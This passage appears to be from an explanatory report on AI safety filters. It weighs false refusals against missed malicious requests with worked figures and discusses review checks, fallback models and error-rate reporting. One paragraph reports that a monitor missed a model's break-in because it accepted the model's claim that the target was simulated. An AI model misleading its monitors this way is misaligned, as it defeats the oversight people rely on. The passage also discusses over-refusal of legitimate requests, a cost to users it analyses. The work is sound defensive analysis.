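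So the change was not clearly risk-superior. Suppose that a service receives 10,000 harmless requests that look dangerous and 1,000 malicious ones, and that the less favourable result applies. The new training would prevent 3,200 false refusals but let through 40 more malicious requests, so it would be worthwhile only if answering a malicious request did less than 80 times as much harm as a false refusal. Results from small models also may not apply to the filters that companies use.

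A developer can also check blocked requests again. When Anthropic searched about 481 million test records for break-ins, a first scan flagged 9.2 million and a Claude model reviewed those. In the invented example, suppose a second check releases 80% of the legitimate requests the filter blocked and 5% of the malicious ones. The service would then block 9,990 legitimate requests and 855 malicious ones, which lowers the ratio of legitimate to malicious blocks from 55.5 to 11.7. The second check should not rely on the requester's own explanation, since an attacker can lie. Anthropic found that a monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the target was simulated.

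A fallback to a less capable model works best when that model can answer most ordinary questions but would give an attacker little help. The fallback is less useful to people who need the stronger model. Verified access helps them, but Mythos 5 runs without cybersecurity filters for its approved customers, so those customers need good containment of their own.

To show whether any of these measures works, developers would have to publish both error rates, broken down by subject and language. A percentage improvement is not enough, because an 85% reduction in wrongly blocked requests could leave either 1% or 10% of legitimate requests blocked.

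False refusals are fairly easy to count. In the example, a reviewer who checked 1,000 blocked requests at random would find about 982 legitimate ones. But a reviewer who checked 1,000 answered requests would probably find no malicious ones, since only about one in 9,500 is. To measure missed attacks, a developer has to send the filter malicious test requests and count how many get through. Attackers will try wordings the testers did not think of, so the published rate of missed attacks is likely to be too low.
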